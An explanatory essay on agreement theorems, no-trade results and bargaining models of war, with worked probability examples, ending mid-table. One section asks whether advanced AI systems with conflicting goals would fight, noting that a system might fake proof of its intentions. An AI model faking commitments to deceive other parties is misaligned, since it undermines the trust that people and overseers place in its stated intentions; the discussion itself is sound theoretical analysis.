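# Agreement theorems, no-trade results and conflict between AI agents

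## Why rival forecasts of a costly fight pose a puzzle

An agreement theorem is a mathematical result about when two agents can hold different estimates of the same uncertain thing. The game theorist Robert Aumann published the first one in 1976. He proved that if two agents start from the same probabilities and reason correctly, their estimates must be equal when those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both agents know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Economists then used similar reasoning to prove no-trade results, which show that it cannot be common knowledge between such agents that both expect to gain from a bet against each other.

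A fight is much like a bet. Two sides stake something, an uncertain event decides who takes it, and each side has its own forecast of that event. Unlike a bet, a fight also destroys part of the stakes. So if correct reasoning rules out the bet, it seems to rule out the fight too, or at least any fight that happens only because each side privately expects to win. Political scientists disagree about whether this inference holds for wars, and people who study advanced AI have asked the same question about AI systems with conflicting goals.

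A "fight" here is any contest that has an uncertain outcome and leaves the two sides with less in total than a settlement would. A settlement is a peaceful division of whatever is in dispute. Theorists have studied war in the most detail, but a lawsuit also fits the definition.

### The bargaining model

Scholars once explained a war mainly by what the attacker wanted from it. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how, since the mid-1990s, widely used textbooks have replaced that account with one that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Wanting the same territory does not explain why two countries fight over it, because they could divide it in line with the likely result of a war without losing lives and money in the fighting.

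Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the model behind this account. Two sides dispute a prize of size 1. A settlement gives side 1 a share x and side 2 the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, side 1 takes everything with probability p, and side 2 takes everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs side 1 an amount c₁ and side 2 an amount c₂, both greater than zero and in the same units as the prize. On average, then, fighting is worth:

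- p − c₁ to side 1
- 1 − p − c₂ to side 2

Side 1 does better by settling when x is more than p − c₁. Side 2 does better by settling when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c₂, that is, when x is less than p + c₂. Both sides therefore do better with any division between p − c₁ and p + c₂, called the bargaining range, than with a fight. The range has width c₁ + c₂ whatever the value of p, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1. If side 1 is stronger, the range moves up and side 1 can expect a larger share, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

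Fearon illustrates the point with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can instead pay $20 each to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both gain from any split that gives each between $31 and $69. The costs in the model also reflect how much the sides care about the prize. Two countries with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

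The result needs three undemanding assumptions. Both sides must accept that p has a true value, even if they do not know it. Neither side may prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. If they dislike gambling, the range of splits that both prefer to fighting gets wider. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. Then an even chance of winning everything is worth the same as a guaranteed quarter, and any split between 0.25 and 0.75 beats fighting even when fighting has no cost. The prize must also be divisible. Some prizes, such as a throne, are not, but Fearon points out that rivals can add side payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

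Fearon therefore argues that to explain a war, one has to show what kept the two sides from agreeing on a division in the range. Showing that a leader expected to gain from the war explains little. Fearon finds two convincing answers for rational leaders. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

### How conflicting forecasts empty the range

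So far both sides have used the same p. Now let each go by its own forecast. Write p₁ for side 1's estimate of its chance of winning and p₂ for side 2's estimate of its own chance. Side 1 will hold out for at least p₁ − c₁, and side 2 for at least p₂ − c₂. The prize cannot cover both demands when

p₁ + p₂ > 1 + c₁ + c₂.

If side 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.70, side 2 puts its own at 0.65, and fighting costs each side 0.1, then side 1 values the fight at 0.60 and side 2 at 0.55. Together they want 1.15 out of a prize of 1, so no division will satisfy both. The estimates sum to 1.35, which is above the threshold of 1.2.

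Disagreement alone does not rule out a deal. Estimates of 0.60 and 0.55 contradict each other, since the two sides' chances of winning cannot sum to 1.15. But the fight is worth 0.50 to side 1 and 0.45 to side 2, so side 1 can take any share between 0.50 and 0.55 without driving side 2 to fight. A deal can also be impossible when only one side thinks it is the favourite, as Fey and Ramsay note in *Mutual Optimism and War*. If an underdog puts its chance at 0.45 and its rival puts its own at 0.80, they will find no deal, because the sum is 1.25.

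Mutual optimism means that both sides, each going only by its own information, prefer fighting to the settlement. If the settlement is an even split, the sides in the first case are mutually optimistic, since 0.60 and 0.55 are both more than 0.50. When the settlement's terms are open to bargaining, Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, use the phrase to mean an empty bargaining range.

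### The claim that wars start this way

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made conflicting forecasts central to *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973 and based on the international wars fought since 1700. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, quotes his claim that a diplomatic crisis usually ends in war when "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". His thesis also covers peace, which according to Kirkus Reviews' summary begins once the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's 2025 edition, quotes a blunter version of the thesis, that the leaders on each side expected victory, which was impossible.

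In the model, that last observation is weaker than it sounds. Two leaders who each put their chances at 0.55 both expect victory, but if fighting would cost each of them 0.1, both would still prefer many settlements to war. Their optimism rules out a deal only when their estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of fighting.

Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, applied similar reasoning to wars already under way, arguing that a war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off. Blainey attributes the conflicting estimates to moods and national feeling. Wittman instead attributes them to the "different sources of information" on which the two sides rely, so they can arise even when both sides reason carefully.

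Fearon's main example of such a disagreement is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 0.95, the estimates sum to 1.45, and the bargaining range was empty unless the two sides' costs together came to at least 0.45 of what they were fighting over. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew more than any European power about how far its own army had improved. The case does not fit the simple story perfectly, because the Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion. They refused to make concessions because they thought that Japan would not dare to attack, so their confidence led to war without requiring them to prefer fighting to a deal.

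### Private information, updating and equilibrium

Rivals' estimates can conflict because emotion biases them, because the problem is so complex that analysts work through it differently, or because each side knows things the other does not. Fearon counts only the last of these, private information, as a fully rational source of disagreement, based on the disputed principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. A small example shows how private information can produce the forecasts in the case above.

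Suppose that each side's army is either strong or weak, that each side can see only its own, and that the four combinations are equally likely. Side 1's chance of winning depends on both armies:

| | Side 2 strong | Side 2 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 strong | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Side 1 weak | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives any information of its own. Here both sides have the same prior, called a common prior, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. Under this prior, side 1's chance of winning is 0.525, the average of the four figures. Side 1 then learns that its army is strong, which rules out the bottom row, and the average of the remaining two figures is 0.70. This new estimate is side 1's posterior. Moving from prior to posterior is called Bayesian updating, and it means discarding the situations that the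 evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. Side 2 learns that its own army is strong, so it keeps only the left-hand column, where its chance of winning is 0.50 or 0.80, and its posterior is 0.65.

Less conclusive evidence works in much the same way. Suppose side 1 has a spy who is right four times in five, whichever kind of army side 2 has, and the spy reports that side 2 is weak. Weak and strong were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of "weak" rises to 0.8, and side 1's forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82. Side 1 has updated correctly even though the spy is wrong this time.

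Without the spy, the two sides' forecasts are 0.70 and 0.65, which left no bargaining range. Neither side has made a mistake, yet anyone who could see both armies would put the chances at 0.50 each. With costs of 0.1, fighting is then worth 0.40 to each side, and any division between 0.40 and 0.60 gives both sides more than that. The two sides could therefore have found a deal by pooling their information. This is why Fearon does not accept private information as a complete explanation of war. Rational leaders know that their own forecast leaves out whatever the rival knows, so something must be keeping them from sharing. Fearon argues that each side can gain by bluffing or by hiding what it has.

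In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a strategy is a rule for what an agent will do given each thing it might learn. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that both armies are visibly strong, and that side 1 proposes a division, which side 2 either accepts or answers by fighting. Side 2 accepts any share of at least 0.40, so side 1 offers exactly 0.40 and keeps 0.60. This is an equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and they do not fight.

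The forecasts of 0.70 and 0.65 are naive because each leaves out what the rival's choice reveals. Suppose that the armies are hidden again, the alternative to fighting is an even split, and a fight needs the consent of both sides. A weak side 2 would never consent, since it values the fight at only 0.20. If side 2 consents, side 1 can therefore conclude that side 2's army is strong. Side 1's chance of winning then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and it should take the split. So "fight whenever your army is strong" cannot be an equilibrium strategy for both sides. Fey and Ramsay generalise this reasoning into a theorem that rules out war from mutual optimism under such conditions.

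### Would rational AI systems fight?

Some people who discuss advanced AI make a bolder claim, that because fighting wastes resources, two agents would fight only if they held different beliefs about how the fight would go. On this view, at least one of them must be mistaken and is worse off for it. Sufficiently rational agents would therefore agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. In one version, the two systems build a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals, weighted by what each system could have won or destroyed in a war.

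This is not true of all fights. Two sides can agree exactly on p and still fail to settle if one of them will be stronger next year and cannot bind itself to honour today's terms. Optimists reply that advanced AI systems would find ways to bind themselves, for instance by building the successor where both sides can watch. Sceptics answer that a system able to prove its intentions may be just as able to fake the proof.

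A related difficulty arises when an agent has a hidden advantage, such as a secret weapon. The weapon entitles it to a larger share, but showing the weapon may ruin it. The optimists suggest that the rival could promise the larger share in advance, provided an agreed inspection confirms the weapon. But saying there is something to inspect already warns the rival, and the agent has to trust the promise before it shows anything. Both positions are informal, and even some of the optimists concede that very little is known about how AI systems would bargain. Clifton takes the sceptical side in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, arguing that artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's, might fail to avoid conflicts that they themselves consider costly, and that greater capability would not be enough to prevent this.

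### Where the views part

In the example with the two armies, side 1 could learn from side 2's consent because the fight required it. Slantchev and Tarar object that requiring consent lets one country impose peace on another that would rather attack. If either side can attack alone, side 1 may not be able to draw the same inference.

The example also assumed that both sides had the same prior. If they had started with different views of how much a strong army matters, they could have shared all their information and still disagreed about who would win. Pooling information also requires each side to believe what the other says, and each has reason to doubt it, because a weak side that passes for strong gets a better deal.

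Finally, the agents have to do the reasoning. Side 1 had to work out what a weak rival would have done and revise a forecast that its own evidence fully supported. Lake and Wan regard doubts about decision-makers' rationality as the major challenge to the bargaining theory of war. AI agents, too, have to be tested to see whether they draw such inferences.

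## Why agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree or bet

In the example with hidden armies, side 1 learned something from side 2's consent because it could work out what kind of opponent would have consented. The agreement theorems extend this inference to any two agents with a common prior. To state them, we have to specify exactly what each agent knows, including what it knows about the other's knowledge.

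### Information partitions and common knowledge

Game theorists start from a list of states. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be, including what each agent has observed. Suppose that there are nine states, equally likely under the common prior, and that side 1 would win a fight in states 3 and 4 and lose it in the rest. Two agents, A and B, are forecasting the fight, and each can narrow the state down only so far:

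- A can tell which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state.
- B can tell which of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it.

Each of these divisions is called an information partition, and its groups are called cells. An event is a set of states, so "side 1 wins" is the event {3, 4}. An agent knows an event if every state in its current cell belongs to that event. If the true state is 1, A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and therefore that it is not 9. B also knows that it is not 9.

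Everyone can know something without it being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing the instructor will be late, but who each think nobody else knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

In state 1 of the nine-state example, both agents know that the state is not 9, but this is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4, where A could not rule out state 5. In state 5, B could not rule out state 7, where A could not rule out state 9. So B does not know that A knows that B knows that A knows that the state is not 9.

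A shorter definition of common knowledge avoids checking an endless list of such sentences. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, call an event self-evident if every agent knows it whenever it happens. A self-evident event therefore consists of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's. An event E is common knowledge in a given state if some self-evident event contains that state and lies entirely inside E. In the example, overlapping cells from the two partitions form a chain from state 1 to state 9, so the only self-evident event is the full set of nine states. At the outset, therefore, only what is true in all nine states is common knowledge.

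### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two agents have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the agents base them on quite different information.

The proof takes a few lines. Let W be the event that side 1 wins, and let a and b be A's and B's posteriors for W. Because these posteriors are common knowledge, there is a self-evident event M that contains the true state and throughout which A's posterior is a and B's is b. M consists of whole cells of A's partition, and for each such cell C,

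P(W and C) = a × P(C).

Adding this up over all of A's cells in M gives

P(W and M) = a × P(M).

But M also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same steps give P(W and M) = b × P(M), and therefore a = b. If A's estimate is the same in every cell of M, it must equal the average chance of W across M. The same is true of B's estimate, so the two are equal. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

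If two sides with a common prior have common knowledge of each other's forecasts of a fight, the theorem implies that those forecasts agree. The two sides with hidden armies put side 1's chance of winning at 0.70 and 0.35, so they cannot have a common prior and common knowledge of these estimates. When the forecasts agree, p₁ + p₂ = 1, which is less than 1 + c₁ + c₂, so the forecasts leave a bargaining range.

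Two agents with a common prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as Aumann shows with four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. The first agent's cells are {w, x} and {y, z}, the second's are {w, x, y} and {z}, and both estimate the probability of the event {w, z}. In state w, the first agent's estimate is 1/2, the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second agent cannot rule out state y, where the first would not know whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge.

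A weaker version of the theorem holds when the agents are less than certain. Suppose that instead of knowing the two estimates, each agent is at least 90% sure of them, at least 90% sure that both are this sure, and so on. Then the estimates can differ by at most 0.1. In general, they can differ by at most one minus the level of confidence, a result that Pacuit and Yang credit to Monderer and Samet, with a later refinement by Neeman. If the combined costs of fighting come to 0.2, 80% confidence at every level is therefore enough to guarantee a bargaining range.

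The proof also uses assumptions that its usual wording leaves out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that it must be common knowledge which prior the agents share and that each of them updates by conditioning on what it learns. Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026), in *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, derive the theorem without assuming that the agents share a picture of some underlying reality. They assume only a shared probability distribution over what each agent might observe and what the outcome might be. Two rivals would then need to agree in advance only on how the evidence each might receive relates to the result of the fight, though even that is a strong and disputed assumption.

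### Reaching agreement by announcing estimates

Two agents who have never spoken will rarely have common knowledge of each other's estimates. They can try to fix this by announcing their estimates to each other. If B trusts A, A's announcement makes A's estimate common knowledge. But it may also change B's estimate, and B's new estimate is not yet common knowledge, so one exchange may not be enough.

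Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Each agent tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other had a single toss, the estimates reveal the results, and both agents move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each is unsure how much weight to give the other's estimate, since 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four. Both will revise, but perhaps to different estimates, which they can then announce.

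In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate a theorem they first proved in 1982. If there are finitely many states, agents who take turns announcing their estimates will stop changing them after a finite number of announcements, and will then agree. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Because there are finitely many states to discard, the announcements eventually convey no new information. The estimates are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

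In the nine-state example, let the true state be 1. A's cell is {1, 2, 3}, and side 1 wins in one of those three states, so A's estimate is 1/3. B's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and side 1 wins in two of those four, so B's estimate is 1/2. A goes first.

| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have announced in those states | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A announces 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
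| B announces 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A announces 1/3 again | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B announces 1/3 | none | – | 1 to 3 |

B learns something from the third announcement, even though A only repeats a number. If the true state had been 4, A would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}. B's announcement of 1/2 would then have eliminated 5 and 6, and A would have become certain that side 1 wins. Because A did not, B can rule out state 4. That leaves B with {1, 2, 3}, where side 1 wins in one state out of three.

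If B leads side 1 and A leads side 2, the two sides are mutually optimistic at the start. Side 1 estimates its chance of winning at 1/2 and side 2 estimates its own at 2/3, which sum to 7/6. No division satisfies both unless the combined costs of fighting are at least 1/6 of the prize. By the end their estimates are 1/3 and 2/3, so any positive cost leaves room for a deal.

A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) stresses that each agent treats the other's number as evidence of what the other must have seen. The agents do not split the difference between 1/3 and 1/2, which would have given 5/12, a probability neither ever holds. Even agents who already agree can therefore have reason to change their estimates. In the review's example, a coin is biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal probability, and someone flips it twice. Each agent sees one of the two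 flips, chosen at random and independently, and both see heads. Both now put the chance of a heads-biased coin at 90%. Once one of them announces this, the other raises its estimate to about 94%, because they may have seen different flips.

Agents who stubbornly repeat conflicting estimates may still be reasoning well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which two agents keep repeating different estimates for that long and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 result is more general. Any finite series of announcements could be the start of a conversation between perfect reasoners, as long as whenever one announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other adopts it at once. For instance, both might announce 1/4 twice and then settle on 3/4. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from a transcript of two rivals' conflicting forecasts alone that either is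 irrational.

### From stated estimates to bets

Rivals usually accept or refuse offers rather than announce probabilities, but an acceptance is also evidence of what they know. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982; journal version 1983) shows that if two people share a prior and know each other's information partitions, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

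In the nine-state example, suppose that B offers A 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if side 1 wins. In state 1, B values the ticket at 50 cents and A values it at 33, so by their initial estimates both would gain. But B would want the ticket only in states 1 to 4. If A's cell were {4, 5, 6}, A would infer from the offer that the state was 4 and the ticket was certain to pay, and would refuse to sell. A would therefore accept the offer only in states 1, 2 and 3, where the ticket is worth 33 cents on average. Once B realises this, B withdraws the offer.

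Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version for any number of traders and any kind of trade. Their no-trade theorem has four conditions:

- The starting allocation is efficient. Before anyone received private information, no trade could have made one trader better off without making another worse off.
- The traders have a common prior. In fact they need a little less than this. They may disagree about how likely each outcome is, provided they agree on how likely each piece of information would be given each outcome.
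- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader is willing to make it.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all of them strictly dislike risk, they do not trade.

The first condition is there because people also trade to insure themselves or to get goods they need. Once they have made all the worthwhile trades of that sort, their only remaining motive is to make a favourable bet. A grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the season is in this position, but anyone willing to take the other side presumably has information too.

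The proof, like Aumann's, averages over a self-evident event. Suppose it is common knowledge that every trader is willing to trade and that at least one expects to gain. Then there is a self-evident event M throughout which every trader is willing. Each trader at least breaks even on average in each of its own cells in M, and therefore across the whole of M. The traders could then have signed a contract, before receiving any information, to carry out the trade if M occurred. No trader would have expected to lose by it and at least one would have expected to gain, which contradicts the assumption that the starting allocation was efficient.

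Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem concerns acts rather than the stated probabilities in Aumann's theorem. Traders need to know only that everyone is willing to trade, not one another's estimates. They will generally keep different posteriors but will not trade on the difference. This makes the theorem more useful than Aumann's for studying conflict, since rivals can observe each other preparing to fight more easily than they can observe each other's forecasts.

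Common knowledge of willingness is much stronger than each side knowing that the other is willing. Milgrom and Stokey show the gap with a bet between two agents in which agent 2 pays agent 1 a dollar if outcome 1 occurs, and agent 1 pays agent 2 a dollar if outcome 2 occurs. Their information depends on a signal with five possible values. The agents share these probabilities:

| Signal | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
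|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1 cannot tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Agent 2 cannot tell signal 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. Agent 1 knows it is 3 or 4 and gives outcome 1 a 2/3 chance. Agent 2 knows it is 2 or 3 and gives outcome 2 a 2/3 chance. Both accept the bet if they act on these naive estimates.

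A slightly more careful agent 1 considers what it can infer from agent 2's acceptance. At first it seems to learn nothing, because agent 2 would also favour outcome 2 if the signal were 4. Agent 2 reaches the same conclusion about agent 1's acceptance, so both still accept.

The argument against the bet starts at the ends of the table. If the signal were 1, agent 2 would know it and refuse, since outcome 1 would be four times as likely as outcome 2. So if agent 1 knows the signal is 1 or 2 and agent 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, which gives agent 1 only a one-in-four chance of winning. Agent 1 should therefore refuse whenever it knows the signal is 1 or 2. By the same argument from the other end, agent 2 should refuse whenever it knows the signal is 4 or 5. That leaves only signal 3, where the two outcomes are equally likely and neither agent gains on average. An agent with even a slight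 dislike of risk will therefore refuse the bet, though an agent that stops after one step of this reasoning will still take it.

The result weakens gradually as priors move apart. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (Hellman, 2012) defines a measure of how far a situation is from having a common prior. If that distance is 0.05, it cannot be common knowledge that each side expects to gain 5% or more of the largest sum at stake.

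### Why the direction of disagreement is unpredictable

Aumann's theorem applies only once the estimates are common knowledge, and a conversation may take a long time to make them so. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves that, given a common prior, no agent can tell another whether the other's future estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one. This holds at any point in a conversation, even if the agents are still receiving new private information.

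After A first announces 1/3, anyone who has heard only this knows that the state is between 1 and 6. B will reply 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, so the average reply is (4 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 1/3, the same as A's announcement. The two figures match because B's reply is an average of side 1's chances over a smaller group of states, and averaging these averages over all six states gives back the original figure.

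Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* illustrates how strange this is by human standards. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it could be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Most people in her place would expect him to move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

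This is slightly too strong as a claim about what Alice herself expects. The average is over every case in which she would have said 90%, and she may know more about her own case than one can tell from her answer. In the nine-state example, A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it is certain that B will reply 1/2. But A cannot announce this prediction and still be right. If A's cell were {4, 5, 6}, A would expect an average reply of only 1/6. So if A adds that it expects B's reply to be higher than its own estimate, B learns that A's cell is {1, 2, 3} and replies 1/3.

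Hanson's proof uses the same averaging as Aumann's. Across any self-evident event, A's estimate, B's estimate and A's forecast of B's estimate all have the same average. Suppose it were common knowledge that A's forecast of B's estimate was at least as high as A's own estimate. Across the self-evident event where this holds, the gap between the two would never be negative but would average zero, so it would always be zero.

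This gives a sharper test of real agents than the agreement theorem, because it can be applied before the conversation ends. If two commanders have each heard the other's forecast, and one can correctly announce that the other will keep giving the lower figure, then they do not share a prior, do not trust what they hear, or are not reasoning as the theorem requires. Hanson still thinks such testing would be far from easy.

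## The view that rational agents cannot fight out of mutual optimism

The traders in the no-trade theorem turn down a bet once they consider why the other side would accept it. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay applied this reasoning to war. They proved that if war requires the consent of both sides, and the sides have a common prior, private optimism on both sides cannot lead them to fight. They concluded that Blainey's and Wittman's explanation of war is incoherent if leaders are rational.

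### A bet on two dice

Fey and Ramsay begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own number. Each then says whether to play, without hearing the other's answer. If both agree, the higher number gains 1, the lower number loses 1, and a tie is worth 0. Both also lose a small amount c, less than 1/6, for playing. If either declines, both get 0.

Suppose the players are naive, so each treats the other's die as equally likely to show any number. With a 4, Alice beats three numbers and loses to two, so her expected gain from playing is 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 before the cost. If the cost is below 1/6, a 4 is worth playing, but a 3 is not, because she would lose more often than she won. Naive players therefore accept on 4, 5 or 6, and since both must accept, they play a quarter of the time.

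But Alice's answer matters only if Bob accepts, because if he declines, she gets 0 whatever she said. She should therefore value the game as if he had accepted. The table gives her average winnings, before subtracting the cost, for different rules Bob might follow.

| Alice's die | Bob accepts on anything | Bob accepts on 4 or more | Bob accepts on 5 or 6 | Bob accepts on 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
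| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

If Bob accepts on 4 or more, a 4 can at best tie, so Alice stops accepting on a 4. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves both accepting on 5 or 6. Now a 5 can at best tie, so they stop accepting on a 5 too. Two players who accept only on a 6 are certain to tie and pay c for nothing, so neither ever plays. (A 5 is in fact a losing bet one step earlier. Against a rival who accepts on 4 or more, it wins, ties and loses equally often, and Alice still pays the cost.)

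For two countries, a high roll corresponds to a private report that a country's troops are good or its allies reliable. If both countries get such reports, both may naively prefer war to a settlement, and the same unravelling follows.

There is also a quicker proof that the game cannot be worth playing for both. Whenever Alice and Bob play, one gains what the other loses and each pays c, so their average results across all the cases in which they play sum to −2c. At least one of them therefore loses on average in those cases and should have declined in some of them. This argument works for dice with any number of sides, and the general proof has the same form.

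### The model and the theorem

In place of dice, Fey and Ramsay use a finite set of states, with a common prior and an information partition for each side. Three pairs of numbers describe each state:

- The sides' chances of winning a war, p₁ and p₂, which sum to 1.
- The shares they would get from a settlement, r₁ and r₂, which also sum to 1.
- The costs of war, c₁ and c₂, which are both greater than zero.

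Each side's strength, its costs and the outcome of negotiations can vary from state to state, so a side may have private information about any of them. The model does not specify how the two sides bargain, since a list of outcomes by state can represent any equilibrium of any bargaining game. Bargaining may be costly, as long as it costs less than war.

The model also has three assumptions about the crisis itself:

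- War is a mutual-consent fight. If its rival stands firm, each side has some action that leads to the settlement instead.
- The sides' actions in the crisis do not affect how well they would do in a war or what the settlement would give them. Neither can gain from a surprise attack or win better terms by making threats.
- War is a public event, meaning that both sides know about it whenever it occurs.

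Theorem 1 states that, under these conditions, there is no equilibrium in which war occurs in any state. The proof assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

1. Let W be the set of states in which war occurs.
2. In every state in W, each side could have had the settlement. Since it chose war, its expected chance of winning must be at least its expected share of the settlement plus its expected cost of fighting.
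3. Because war is a public event, W is self-evident, so it consists of whole cells of each side's partition.
4. Side 1's inequality holds in each of its cells in W, so it holds on average across W: E[p₁ | W] ≥ E[r₁ | W] + E[c₁ | W]. In the same way, E[p₂ | W] ≥ E[r₂ | W] + E[c₂ | W].
5. Add the two inequalities. The chances of winning sum to 1, and so do the shares, which gives 1 ≥ 1 + E[c₁ + c₂ | W]. This is impossible, because the costs are greater than zero.

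Two rivals' forecasts of winning can sum to more than 1 when each rival averages over a different cell, as the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.65 did in the example with hidden armies. Once both average over the same states, W, their forecasts must sum to 1.

The theorem holds whether one side already knows the other's choice or both choose at the same time. In the dice game, Alice does not yet know whether Bob will play, but her choice matters only if he does, so the same averaging applies.

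Wittman's argument corresponds to the special case in which the settlement is the same in every state. Fey and Ramsay point out that any fixed division then prevents war, however lopsided. This shows how strong the consent assumption is. If the settlement gave 99% of the prize to side 1, side 2 would usually rather fight, but side 1 would choose the settlement and side 2 could do nothing about it. Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption for this reason.

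### When the settlement is uncertain too

Fey and Ramsay present their result as an extension of the no-trade theorem. In the version of that theorem they describe, an agent compares a risky asset with a fixed payoff. Their own result treats both war and peace as uncertain, and each side may know something about either.

Suppose, in the example of the two hidden armies, that war costs each side 0.05 and the settlement now partly follows the balance of power. Side 1 gets 0.60 if only its own army is strong, 0.40 if only side 2's is strong, and 0.50 otherwise. If side 1's army is strong, it expects 0.55 from a settlement and 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 from war. If side 2's army is strong, it expects 0.55 from a settlement and 0.60 from war. When both are strong, both therefore naively prefer war, even though both expect good terms. But once again only a strong side would consent to war. If both consent,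 both must be strong, so war is worth 0.45 to each and the settlement is worth 0.50.

A rival may also choose war because it expects bad terms from a settlement, rather than because it expects to win. The other side still has a reason to settle in that case, since the shares sum to 1 and it would get more if the rival got less.

The contrast with earlier work is smaller than it first appears. Milgrom and Stokey already allowed what each trader starts with to vary with the state, so the payoff from not trading could vary too. A clearer difference is that war destroys value. Risk-neutral agents might still accept the five-signal bet when the signal is 3, but they would refuse if the bet destroyed any value.

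### Agents that ignore information

Perfect reasoners can learn from the absence of news. Real leaders may fail to do so, and they may also ignore news they dislike. Suppose that spies tell a leader whenever the rival acquires a new weapon, and only then. A perfect reasoner who hears nothing concludes that there is no new weapon, while a less attentive leader still thinks there might be one.

To allow for such agents, Fey and Ramsay replace the partition with a looser description of what an agent knows. For each state, they specify the set of states that the agent considers possible, and these sets may overlap. The inattentive leader considers only "weapon" possible if there is a weapon, but both "weapon" and "no weapon" if there is not. Theorem 2 states that war still cannot occur in equilibrium if it is a public event, the sides have a common prior, and each side's sets meet two conditions:

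- They are nondeluded, meaning that the agent always considers the true state possible.
- They are nested, meaning that any two of the agent's sets either have no states in common or one contains the other.

The proof needs only one change, which is to replace the cells in the averaging step with the largest of the agent's sets containing each state in W. This works because the agent's sets are nested, so these largest sets do not overlap, and together they make up W.

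Fey and Ramsay give examples to show that war becomes possible if either condition fails. Without the first, a side that is certain to lose may rule out the true state and be confident of winning. The example for nestedness has four states:

| State | Prior probability | Winner | States side 1 considers possible | Side 1's estimate of its chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | Side 2 | 1, 2 | 3/5 |
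| 2 | 3/8 | Side 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | Side 2 | 2, 3 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | Side 1 | 4 | 1 |

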